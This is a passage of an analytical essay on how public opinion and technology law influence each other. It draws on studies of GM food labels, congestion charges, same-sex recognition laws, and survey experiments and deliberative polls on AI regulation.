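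Even the remaining differences between income groups may be inflated. *On Policy Responsiveness* (2026) points out that most of the survey questions offered no "don't know" option. If one group knows less about a subject and guesses more, its results will differ from the other's even if everyone with a real opinion agrees.

Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this. They accepted that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but objected to "democracy by coincidence", in which people win only when they happen to agree with those who have real influence. The two sides are largely answering different questions. The critics have shown that middle-income Americans rarely lose to richer ones, while Gilens and Page asked whether policymakers were responding to middle-income Americans at all. The two groups' preferences are so similar that I doubt these data can settle that question.

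The finding about interest groups is probably more useful for technology law than the finding about income, and the replies about income do little to weaken it. Universities and companies lobbied hard over both recombinant DNA and internet platforms, while nothing in either history suggests a fight between the rich and the middle class. Party may also matter more than income. Enns found far more room for unequal representation between strong Democrats and strong Republicans than between income groups, and those partisans are also furthest apart on what is wrong with Section 230.

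### Which issues get into the sample

Paul Burstein, an American sociologist who has written several reviews of this research, argued in 2006 that its estimates of public influence were too high because the studies rely on polls and so cover only issues that pollsters choose to ask about. Those issues are unusually salient, and politicians have the most reason to heed the public on them.

Gilens and Page admit the same about their own data. They studied only proposals that somebody thought worth a national survey question, so narrow matters, such as a tax break for one or two firms, are underrepresented. They expect this to hide some of the influence of lobbies, which often face no opposition on such matters.

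Barabas (2016) compared two ways of studying government responsiveness to public opinion. One starts with polls and checks what the government did, while the other starts with issues on the legislative agenda and looks for polls about them. The two methods gave different results, and polls often included no question on the specific options legislators were considering.

Congress passed Section 230 in the middle of the period that Gilens covered, but the law could not enter the data without a poll on the question. The same is true of the American rules on GM food and recombinant DNA, whatever years a study covers. Laws that lead opinion are usually ones that nobody has polled about, so these samples are bound to contain too few of them. A high rate of agreement between opinion and policy is therefore weak evidence of how often law comes first.

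Salience can also distort opinion on the issues that studies do include. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* covers American states during the 2014 campaigns, when the troubled launch of the 2010 health care law was still a political issue. Attention to that law probably influenced opinion on separate programmes, such as state health insurance for children.

Researchers can measure public opinion with referendum votes instead of polls. Matsusaka (2024) studied 33 laws in 10 states that opponents had forced to a referendum, comparing 4,192 votes by individual legislators with the result in each legislator's own district. This method compares the positions of representatives and voters on exactly the same text, which a poll almost never allows. It has its own selection problem, because only laws that have angered someone are forced to a referendum.

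Pollsters also tend to ask about a bill because legislators are already debating it. Marplan, for example, asked the British about embryo research two months after the Commons had voted to ban most of it. In a data set that begins with the poll, any law that followed would look like a response to opinion, even though the political process had started first.

### Attention to AI in Congress, 2017–2019

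The closest thing to a test on technology is Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He examined whether the public's attention to AI rose before or after that of Congress, but did not compare opinions with laws.

Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He used keyword lists to identify those about innovation and the economy, ethics, or international competition, and counted each kind by week.

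His first method measures how two of these weekly counts are related, after accounting for each count's own recent values. The table shows how much one group's output changes, as a percentage of its weekly average, when another's rises by an unusually large amount (one standard deviation).

| Relationship | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public → Congress | 22.4% | 20.2% | 13.1%* | 3.7%* |
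| Congress → public | 2.4% | 1.7% | 2.8%* | 1.4%* |
| *New York Times* → Congress | 13.1% | 18.0% | 13.6%* | 3.7%* |
| Congress → *New York Times* | 8.5% | 9.0% | 6.1%* | 1.2%* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The contrast between 22.4 and 2.4 percent does not prove that the public leads. This method compares counts from the same week, so it cannot show who moved first. Congress averaged fewer than seven tweets a week about AI, while the public averaged more than 31,000, and a small count varies much more in percentage terms. The same link between the two would therefore produce a large percentage in one direction and a small one in the other. The two results have almost the same statistical significance.

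Schiff's second method does test which came first. It predicts each count from all three counts in the previous two weeks. He found that the public's earlier tweets helped to predict what Congress tweeted, even after allowing for Congress's own earlier tweets, and that the reverse was not true, so by this test the public moved first. Public attention accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention, while Congress had no comparable influence on the public. The newspaper's effect on Congress was smaller and uncertain.

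The study found that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Schiff concludes that Congress may listen to the public only when it talks about the economic side of AI. I am more cautious about ethics. The estimated effect there was 0.26 extra tweets a week, compared with 0.46 for innovation, and a difference of 0.2 tweets a week is weak evidence that Congress ignored one kind of message and heeded the other.

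The simple trends are more informative here. In three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that were about ethics rose from almost zero to about half, while the share of the public's rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress must have gotten most of their interest in ethics from somewhere other than the hashtag.

Schiff warns that coming first does not prove causation. A product launch might prompt both enthusiasts and senators' staff to tweet, with the staff taking longer to do so.

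The members of the public in Schiff's study were people who used #AI. They are hardly typical citizens, and Schiff thinks the group's make-up explains why they preferred talking about innovation. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) examined 100 policy topics on social media and found that the general public did not lead Congress, though more attentive groups did so modestly. The two studies may be consistent if #AI users count as an attentive group.

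Schiff's data end almost three years before ChatGPT came out. In the period they cover, AI was a specialist subject, and both chambers of Congress together posted about one tweet a day about it. He notes that concern about AI safety has since become a prominent theme that his three categories do not capture. No study with the same design seems to cover later years, so his results describe how Congress began paying attention to AI before most voters did.

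## Studies of opinion before and after a law takes effect

Studies that cover many issues mostly test whether governments follow the public. Testing whether a law changes people's minds requires a different design, because opinion on a contested subject is often already changing before the law takes effect. Two polls, one before that date and one after, can't separate the law's effect from that of everything else that happened in between, so researchers also poll a second place that had the same news but not the law.

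### Difference-in-differences

Suppose the province of Northland makes delivery drones carry a licence number that people on the ground can read, and neighbouring Southland does not. Before the rule, 40 percent of Northlanders and 30 percent of Southlanders are comfortable with the drones. A year later the figures are 55 and 38 percent. Northland has gained 15 points, but Southland has gained 8 without any rule, so the estimated effect is

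(55 − 40) − (38 − 30) = 15 − 8 = 7 points.

The method subtracts the initial 10-point gap, so the two places need not have started with the same opinions. It does require that Northland would also have gained 8 points without the rule, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe Northland without the rule, so researchers look at earlier polls. If a poll a year before the first one had found 25 percent in Northland and 22 percent in Southland, then Northland was already gaining 7 points a year more than Southland, and the rule probably did nothing.

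The assumption can easily fail when places choose their own laws, because a legislature is more likely to act where opinion is already changing fast. The law would then appear to have shaped opinion when it had actually followed it. Spillovers make the effect look too small, as would happen if Southlanders read about the numbered drones next door and relaxed.

### Vermont's labels on genetically modified food

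In spring 2014, Vermont passed a law that required simple labels on food, such as "produced using genetic engineering", from 1 July 2016. It was the only American state to put such a law into effect. A federal law overrode it later in July, but labelled packets stayed on the shelves for months. Many scientific organisations had opposed compulsory labels, and critics feared that shoppers would read them as warnings. Supporters thought labels would give people a sense of control.

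Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, tested the two predictions with 7,871 survey responses. They matched telephone surveys of Vermonters, from three dates before the labels and two after, with online surveys of people in the rest of the country. The table uses a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean more opposition or concern. The gap is the simple difference between their averages.

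| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (labels on shelves) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

With the survey dates pooled, opposition in Vermont was 0.62 points higher than in the rest of the country before the labels and 0.34 points higher afterwards, a relative fall of 0.28. Adjusting for age, income, party and other characteristics hardly changed this. But the study's main result, a 19 percent reduction in opposition, comes from a model that allowed separate trends for Vermont and the other states and estimated a fall of 0.594 points. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so this estimate in effect depends on the assumption that it would have kept rising without them.

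Kolodinsky and Lusk divided 0.594 by 3.077, the level their model predicted for Vermont after labelling, which gives about 19 percent. The same calculation with the simpler estimate gives about 8 percent. Both figures are percentages of a score whose lowest possible value is 1, so neither is the share of opponents who changed their minds.

A bigger problem is that much of the effect depends on a peak in March 2016 and a dip that November. Leaving out the peak cuts the simple estimate roughly in half. By March 2017, the gap was back to about where it had been three years earlier, before the legislature passed the law. The labels may have calmed people for a few months, or one unusual survey may have exaggerated the drop.

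The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, while other Americans said how worried they were that GM food they ate over the next two weeks would be a health hazard. Subtracting the initial gap between the groups removes a constant difference between the questions, but not the effect of an event that changes answers to only one of them. For example, a news story about weedkillers and wildlife could raise opposition to GM crops without raising worry about health.

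Some other explanations look less likely. Vermont's legislature passed the law without a ballot campaign, so campaign advertising was not swaying voters. Excluding neighbouring states, where labelled food might have been on sale, left the estimate almost unchanged. Vermonters were no more likely to have seen information about genetic engineering after the labels appeared than before. This counts against a burst of publicity as the cause, but it also makes it unclear how many shoppers noticed the labels.

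There is fairly good evidence that the labels did not frighten people, since average opposition in Vermont was lower on both later dates than in the last survey before the labels. The evidence that they reassured people for long is much weaker. There is also no sign that passing the law by itself changed opinion in the way the expressive theory would predict, because opposition in Vermont was slightly higher in March 2015 than a year earlier.

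*GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found that students with negative attitudes to GM food did not avoid it when it was labelled. The study raised the possibility that Americans would be indifferent to the federal "bioengineered" label, which became compulsory in January 2022.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

Laws on other subjects have changed opinion more than Vermont's did. Béland and colleagues give smoking bans as one example. Those bans differ from most technology laws in that the medical evidence was decades old when many of them passed, and anyone who walks into a bar can tell at once whether the ban is working.

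A congestion charge, a fee for driving into a busy part of a city, is similarly hard to miss. Stockholm's began as a broken promise. The Social Democratic mayor had pledged that there would be no road tolls, but after the 2002 election the Green Party demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, used six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. These are the shares in favour, leaving out those who did not know:

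| Year | Stage | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | After the charge became permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | | 67% |
| 2011 | | 68% |

In the September 2006 referendum, 53 percent of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge. The law came first, and opinion then moved a long way towards it.

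Eliasson found that only a small part of the change in opinion came from drivers seeing the charge work, which is the usual explanation. Traffic into and out of the centre did fall by about 22 percent. But belief in the benefits rose only a little in 2006 and was back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among car owners who often paid, support rose from 15 to 53 percent.

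People had also expected crowded trains, jams on the ring roads and technical failures, but these problems did not appear. Eliasson thinks relief may have raised support, especially among drivers who found that their lives changed little, but he doubts it could explain such a large rise in every group.

In 2006, 29 percent of Stockholmers said they had become more positive about the congestion charge that year, but only 13 percent said so when asked about the same year in a 2007 survey. Asking people whether a law changed their views is therefore a poor substitute for asking their views before and after it takes effect.

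These surveys had no comparison group. Eliasson points out that people in Helsinki and Lyon had concerns about the environment and traffic similar to those in Stockholm, and that their attitudes to a charge resembled Stockholm's before the trial. This supports the idea that experience of the charge changed attitudes in Stockholm, although it compares cities at one moment rather than changes within each city.

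Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, compared four cities and concluded that the later support came mainly from people's tendency to favour the status quo, and that their underlying attitudes had not changed much. This matters for interpreting the Stockholm result. If people come to accept a rule because it exists, a bad rule could gain support in the same way as a good one.

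People do not always come to accept a congestion charge, however. In Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, opinion was still evenly divided after a year of charging, according to KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Börjesson told the university that congestion was less serious there and that officials had mistakenly promoted the charge as a source of revenue.

### New York since 2025

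New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had halted the plan the previous June, saying it might hurt the city's economic recovery. A month before the charge began, voters statewide opposed it by 51 percent to 29, according to Siena College's *Hochul Job Approval & Favorability Ratings Up a Little, Remain Negative* (2024).

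Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, surveyed people in and around the city twice before the toll and again a month after it began, and re-interviewed some of them. Support rose from 38 to 41 percent, while opposition fell by 8 points overall and by 7 points among Republicans. The share who could correctly name the toll rose from 35 to 53 percent.

Like Eliasson, Yang found that personal benefit did not explain increased support well. People whose own commutes had become faster noticed the improvement but were no more likely than others to become more supportive. Beliefs about traffic in general seemed to matter more. Yang also found that 33 percent of people drove once the toll came in, though only 20 percent had expected to.

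Other polls gave very different results depending on the question. In a February 2025 release, the Partnership for New York City, a business group, reported that only 27 percent of the state's voters supported the toll but that 59 percent thought President Trump should allow it to continue. In March, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that the city's voters opposed the toll by 54 percent to 41. The trade magazine Mass Transit (2025) reported that in a Siena poll the same month, 42 percent of city voters said the toll should stay and 35 percent said it should not. An official of the transit agency told Streetsblog New York City (2025) that residents "solidly support the program", although support in the Siena poll was below half.

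Many people evidently would not have chosen the toll but did not want it removed, or at least did not want Trump to remove it. A pollster who asks "do you support it?" before a law and "should it stay?" afterwards will find a gain in support even if nobody has changed their mind. The gain in New York was also modest. Siena College (2025) found that in June 2025 voters across the state still wanted to end the toll by 44 percent to 37, although a plurality in the city wanted to keep it.

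The toll's effects gave critics little evidence against it. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* estimated that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11 percent and had little effect on consumer spending or foot traffic. By January 2026 the political uproar had largely faded, according to WNYC's *Congestion Pricing One Year Later*.

A stronger test of how the toll affected opinion in New York needs a comparison with cities that have no toll. *The New York congestion charge* (Carattini, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to survey 4,000 people in the New York area, 1,125 in each of four other American metropolitan areas, and further samples in London and Singapore, which already had charges. The researchers intended to interview people in December 2024 and again six months later. The paper also describes an earlier Swiss study of a fee on each bag of household rubbish,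 in which support rose substantially where the fee was new and did not change in a comparison group already used to paying it.

### Laws on same-sex couples

The strongest cross-country evidence concerns the legal recognition of same-sex couples, a subject far from technology. Most people had opinions on homosexuality long before any parliament considered recognition, and recognition cost objectors no money and changed little in their daily lives. Studying these laws can therefore show whether a legal decision changes established views, but not how people form views of something unfamiliar.

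In *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?*, Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) used surveys from 2002 to 2016 to compare European countries that recognised same-sex relationships in different years. Attitudes to sexual minorities improved more in countries that had introduced recognition. The improvement began only after the laws took effect, which is consistent with parallel trends beforehand. Attitudes on other social issues showed no matching change, though they would have if those countries were simply becoming more liberal. The improvement appeared across demographic groups.

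On the policy site VoxEU, Aksoy and colleagues add that acceptance stayed low or fell further in many countries that legislated against recognition, and suggest that legislators may be partly to blame. This is weaker evidence, because governments are more likely to pass such laws where hostility is already common or growing.

A study in the United States found a different result over a much shorter time. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, the psychologists Tankard and Paluck questioned 1,063 people five times around the June 2015 ruling that let same-sex couples marry throughout the country. After the ruling, people believed other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change. The last interviews took place only four weeks after the decision, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe.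 Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, so the study could not have detected a slower change. Because the ruling applied everywhere at once, there was also no untreated group for comparison.

The two studies could both be right if a law first changes what people think their neighbours believe and only later, in some cases, their own beliefs. Three months into Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, parents' ideas of what other families did had changed, but their support for the ban had not.

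### Backlash and no effect

A comparison among American states found that opinion can shift differently depending on who changes the law. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* reports that thirty-five states had legalised same-sex marriage themselves by 2015, and that anti-gay bias fell more sharply after they did. In the other fifteen, bias had also been falling but rose after the Supreme Court imposed the change. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, told the news site Inverse that the federal decision had probably made people feel their values were under threat. He suspected that the rise had since levelled off or reversed.

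Opposition was strongest in the states that waited for the court, so the study can't show whether people resented that the decision came from outside or disliked the decision itself. The result does fit the prediction that a law will persuade people less, or even repel them, when they distrust the institution behind it.

Laws can also leave public opinion almost unchanged. In the 1990s, some American liberals argued that stricter rules on welfare payments would make the public less hostile to the poor and more willing to spend on them. In *A Public Transformed?*, Soss and Schram found that the welfare reform that followed produced few changes in mass opinion, though it was one of the most publicised domestic laws of the decade.

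The wider literature does not show a reliable effect either. Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, reviewed 65 published studies and found that results varied greatly, with larger effects on political participation than on other outcomes. The published studies may also overstate these effects, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find one.

### When opinion moves towards a law

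Direct experience is the best-supported condition for opinion to shift in favour of a law. Swiss households became more supportive of the rubbish fee when they began paying it, and Stockholm differed from Helsinki and Lyon mainly in having experienced a congestion charge. But experience seems to change opinion across a whole city, not just among the people most affected, since Stockholm residents who never paid the charge also became more supportive. Living among people who have adjusted to a rule may be enough to change someone's opinion of it.

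A visible benefit increases support for a law less than its advocates suppose. Gothenburg had lighter traffic than Stockholm, and so less to gain from a congestion charge, and its residents were slower to accept one. But in Stockholm, support continued after people stopped believing the charge was working, and in New York, shorter journeys did not win over the people who benefited from them. The benefit may matter most at the start, when a dramatic result changes the news coverage. In Stockholm, 3 percent of newspaper articles on the charge were positive before the trial, compared with 42 percent after it began.

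The third condition, that feared harms fail to appear, was plausibly met in all the toll cities and is consistent with Vermont, where critics had predicted alarm. It requires people to have had definite fears about the rule beforehand. In Stockholm, years of angry debate made the uneventful result noticeable.

### Whether anyone would notice a rule on frontier AI

Most safety rules for frontier AI would meet these conditions poorly. If a law required a company to test a model for dangerous abilities and report the results to a regulator, people using the model would notice no change. They would have nothing to get used to and no benefit to see, and few would have had fears about the rule that experience could dispel. Even with New York's toll, which had been in the news for years and charged drivers $9 at a time, nearly half of Yang's respondents could not name the amount a month after it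 began.

Disclosure rules would be easier to see. At least two-thirds of New York voters in the June 2025 Siena poll supported making state agencies reveal when they use AI. A notice on a government letter would resemble Vermont's label and, judging by Vermont, would probably not alarm people, but it might not change their opinion of AI for long.

People notice a rule fastest when it takes something away, as the petition against Britain's age checks suggests. A rule that delayed a popular model or withdrew one of its features could provoke a similar protest, and users would feel the delay long before anyone could show them what it had prevented.

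Measuring the effect would be difficult too. A company often releases the same model in many countries, so a safety law in one of them may change the product everywhere and leave no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier models also improve so quickly that people interviewed a year apart would be judging different technology. Researchers could at least ask whether people have heard of the rule, as Yang did with the toll, and begin surveying before the bill is in the news.

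## Survey experiments and organised public deliberation

Researchers running a before-and-after study have to wait for a legislature to act, and they need a similar place where the legislature did nothing. Survey researchers can avoid both problems by creating their own comparison groups. They can also ask about hypothetical laws and scandals, which is useful for studying frontier AI. But they usually measure how people react to a few paragraphs on a screen, minutes after reading them.

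### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers divide a sample at random and change one thing between the groups, such as the wording of a question, a piece of information, or the name of a politician who endorses a policy. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in the opinions they held beforehand, so any difference in their answers must come from the change or from chance.

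Suppose 2,000 people answer a question about delivery drones, and half of them, picked at random, first read that every drone has a government licence. Afterwards 48 percent of the readers are comfortable with the drones, compared with 42 percent of the others. The estimated effect is 6 points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a result typically varies by chance, is

√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 1,000 + 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

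or 2.2 points. The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 1.6 to 10.4 points. The sentence about licences almost certainly made people more comfortable, but the experiment can't show whether it helped a lot or hardly at all.

### Whether a label acts as a warning

A compulsory label on GM food tells shoppers what is in the packet. It may also suggest that the government had a reason to require the disclosure, which would be an expressive effect of the law. The Vermont study could not separate these effects because it measured only how opposed people were to GM food.

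Experiments on labelling have had mixed results. *How consumers use mandatory GE labels* (2023) reviews several of them. Kanter and colleagues found in 2009 that labelling some milk as coming from cows not given rBST, a synthetic growth hormone, stigmatised ordinary milk and made people less willing to buy it. But in an experimental auction in India, Bansal and colleagues found that the information on a label mattered more to bidders than any warning it implied.

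A larger experiment, on strawberries, apples and potatoes, found no such stigma. More than 1,300 people in the United States chose among products with different labels. A "not GM" label on some produce did not reduce demand for conventional produce, but a "GM" label increased demand for unlabelled produce. Shoppers may have reasoned that if GM produce had to be labelled, unlabelled produce was not GM. The label would then have been useful to people who already wanted to avoid GM food, though it could also have put off people who had not thought about it before.

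Lusk and Rozan found in a 2008 mail survey that Americans who believed their government already required GM labels were more likely to think GM food unsafe. These people may have treated the legal requirement as evidence of danger, or they may have already thought the food unsafe and assumed that the government must be doing something about it. Only random assignment could tell these explanations apart.

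### A scandal in another country

Rules in one country may also depend on events in another. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, tested this with gene editing. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,075 Americans, all of whom read a short explanation of the technology. A control group then went straight to the questions, while the others first read an invented news story, dated six months in the future, about scientists who had deleted genes linked to cancer from a group of infants. The story was randomly set in the United States, Britain or China.

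Respondents then rated their agreement with four statements from 0 to 10. The American scandal lowered support for patients' access to gene-editing treatments, for government funding of the research, and for the view that most US scientists work safely and responsibly, each by about half a point. The Chinese scandal also lowered all three, including Americans' confidence in their own scientists. The British scandal clearly reduced support for funding, had a weaker effect on support for access, and did not affect confidence in scientists.

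O'Brien-Udry and Pratt could not distinguish the effects of foreign scandals from those of the domestic one, but with 1,075 people split into four groups, their survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

None of the scandals increased demand for stricter regulation. Many people in the control group already wanted strict rules, so demand had little room to rise. If the same is true of other technologies, a scandal may reduce support for the technology more than it increases demand for a law.

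The experiment varied where the scandal happened but did not tell participants how strict that country's rules were, so it did not test whether lax regulation abroad lowers trust at home. As further support for that link, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt tracked more than 100,000 gene researchers and found that they became more likely to move to countries with looser rules after the editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012. They estimate that Germany, which has strict rules, lost about 31 researchers this way between 2012 and 2019. That is a small number, and they acknowledge that the claim that such moves lead to more scandals is speculation.

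### Question wording and arguments about AI

One of the simplest wording experiments on AI found almost no effect. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It gave one group no context, a second the case for a pause, and a third the cases for and against. Support was 58, 61 and 60 percent respectively. A majority supported the pause without being given any arguments, but the stability of that support may reflect either a settled view or a general unease that arguments don't change.

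A fuller briefing does not seem to reduce support for AI regulation much. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 read briefings and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had checked. Afterwards, 79 percent wanted a government test for any new AI program that would make important decisions about people, such as in healthcare or banking, and 78 percent wanted the government to have the power to audit such programs already in use. According to the University of Maryland, which houses the program, people were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation but favoured the rules anyway.

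The survey had no control group that answered without the briefing, so it can't show how many people's views the arguments changed. The researchers also described the preventive approach as "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". The comparison is fair in some ways, but drug testing is a familiar and popular kind of regulation, and opponents might have preferred a comparison with a licence to publish software.

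Asking people to choose between alternatives is a harder test of their support than presenting them with arguments, because people can agree with almost any precaution if it appears to have no downside. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative. Support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight wordings. Only 38 percent chose a ban on data centres when safeguards were the alternative. The institute is an advocacy group and wrote the questions, so the consistent direction of the answers is more informative than the size of any one majority.

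A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between packages of rules whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each package put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Before choosing, people read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or war.

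People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference appeared in all seven countries, although in China it was not statistically significant. The differences on who should regulate, and at what level, were only about a quarter as large and less consistent:

| Choice | Overall preference | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
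| Safety or innovation | Safety | Weak in India, not significant in China |
| Government or companies | Government | Brazil slightly preferred companies; India and South Africa had no clear preference |
| International or national rules | International | China preferred national rules; the US had no clear preference |

On workplace issues, people had no clear preference between government and companies. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and the market, does not match what Americans want. That is fair on safety, but the findings also suggest that legislators have a good deal of freedom in designing the rules, since most of the public's preferences about institutions are weak.

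The most dramatic arguments may not be the best at raising concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more with harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, than with human extinction. Some of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work, though perhaps also a prior view. A larger randomised trial by the British organisation Social Change Lab, described in the essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, supports this finding. Among 3,467 British adults in March 2026, extinction did least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

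Willingness to act on an issue is closer to salience than to support. Someone may think extinction is the gravest risk and still be more likely to write to a politician about a data centre next door. Supporters of rules on frontier AI therefore face an awkward choice between emphasising the harms that mobilise people best and the harms those rules address, which are often different.

### Party cues

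A party cue tells people which party or politician supports a policy. Cues should be strongest on subjects where people know little and the parties have not yet taken clear sides, because voters can then use the endorsement in place of an opinion of their own. AI seems to meet both conditions. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and widespread pessimism about its effect on jobs, but AI had not become a strongly polarising issue.

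In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues reported in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI. They call the parties "of one mind" because party made no significant difference after controlling for ideology, age and other characteristics. But support still differed by 12 points, and controlling for ideology removes part of what distinguishes Republicans from Democrats.

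Confidence in the regulator is more open to party influence than support for regulation is. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. The obvious explanation is that a Republican was president, though other causes are possible because the comparison was not randomised. A voter who wants strict rules but distrusts the government that would write them may respond very differently to a bill than to a poll question.

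Parties could also use economic divisions. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Borwein and colleagues. People who see AI as a threat to workers tended to want rules that delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs already matched party preferences to some extent. Because the survey measured existing beliefs, it shows where a cue might work but not how much it would change anyone's views. An experiment registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, asked people to reflect on their economic or other identity before dividing $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI.

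### Telling people that AI is regulated

Telling people that the government regulates AI could raise their trust by suggesting that somebody has checked it, or lower their trust by suggesting that it needs checking. Direct tests are hard to find, and the nearest evidence concerns individual products. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, studied labels that describe how well an AI product protects data. People who saw no label had an intermediate level of trust in the product, which suggests that labels can raise or lower trust depending on what they disclose.

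That is encouraging for disclosure rules, because a label that could only reassure would be little more than advertising. It is weaker evidence of how people respond to laws. A good data-protection label describes the product, whereas "AI is regulated" describes a government's intentions, and its effect depends on whether the customer trusts that government. An experiment on responses to laws would need at least three groups: one that hears nothing about regulation, one that hears that a law exists, and one that also hears that the product has passed its tests.

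### "GM Nation?"

Survey experiments change a few sentences of what respondents read, while deliberation gives people time, information and others to argue with. Britain tried deliberation on a national scale with "GM Nation?", a public debate that the government sponsored in the summer of 2003 before deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops. An independent steering board ran the debate, and anyone could attend one of hundreds of local meetings. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Most were hostile to GM crops, and more than half said the crops should never be grown in Britain.

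Attendance was voluntary, and that alone could produce such a result. If 10 percent of the public firmly oppose a technology, 5 percent firmly support it, and the other 85 percent have no strong view and stay at home, two-thirds of the people at the meetings will be opponents.

The steering board had foreseen the problem and recruited 77 other people to represent the wider public. They met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about and discussing GM crops, and then met again. At first they were less hostile than the people at the open meetings. By the end they were more willing to accept that the technology might have some benefits, especially in medicine and for poor countries, but more worried about its risks. The board concluded that the more people learned about GM crops, the more their attitudes hardened.

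This is evidence against the idea that opposition comes mainly from ignorance. It is weaker evidence about what the whole country would have thought, because only 77 people took part and there was no comparison group that did not deliberate. Some of the change could have come from that summer's newspapers.

It also contrasts with the advice of the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which favoured letting recombinant DNA research go ahead. Learning more about a technology therefore does not push opinion in a fixed direction. The Cambridge board could attach conditions and was judging research in laboratories that already had safety rules. The British groups were considering food they would eat and crops in open fields, seven years after the BSE crisis.

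### Deliberative polls on AI

The deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University devised in 1988, is designed to avoid weaknesses like those of "GM Nation?". Organisers recruit a representative sample, survey it, give it balanced briefings and access to experts, and have it talk in small groups. They then repeat the survey and also question a control group that did not deliberate. Fishkin says this overcomes "rational ignorance", because a person has little reason to study a bill as one voter among millions but does have reason as one member of a group of ten. According to democracy.community, Stanford's online version limits each speaking turn to 45 seconds and prompts quiet participants.

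In October 2025 Stanford held a public deliberation on Colorado's AI act, a law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and healthcare. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. Colorado had passed the act the year before, so the deliberation could inform changes to the law but not its passage.

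Samples of this size can detect only large effects. If about half of each national group supported a rule at the end, the groups would have to differ by about 9 points for the gap to clearly exceed chance. The Colorado groups would have to differ by about 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation is more precise, which is why deliberative polls survey the same people twice.

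A second forum, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they became open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. British opinion on embryo research followed a similar pattern in Marplan's 1985 poll. In both cases, people accepted a use on a condition, and a poll that omitted the condition would have missed their view.

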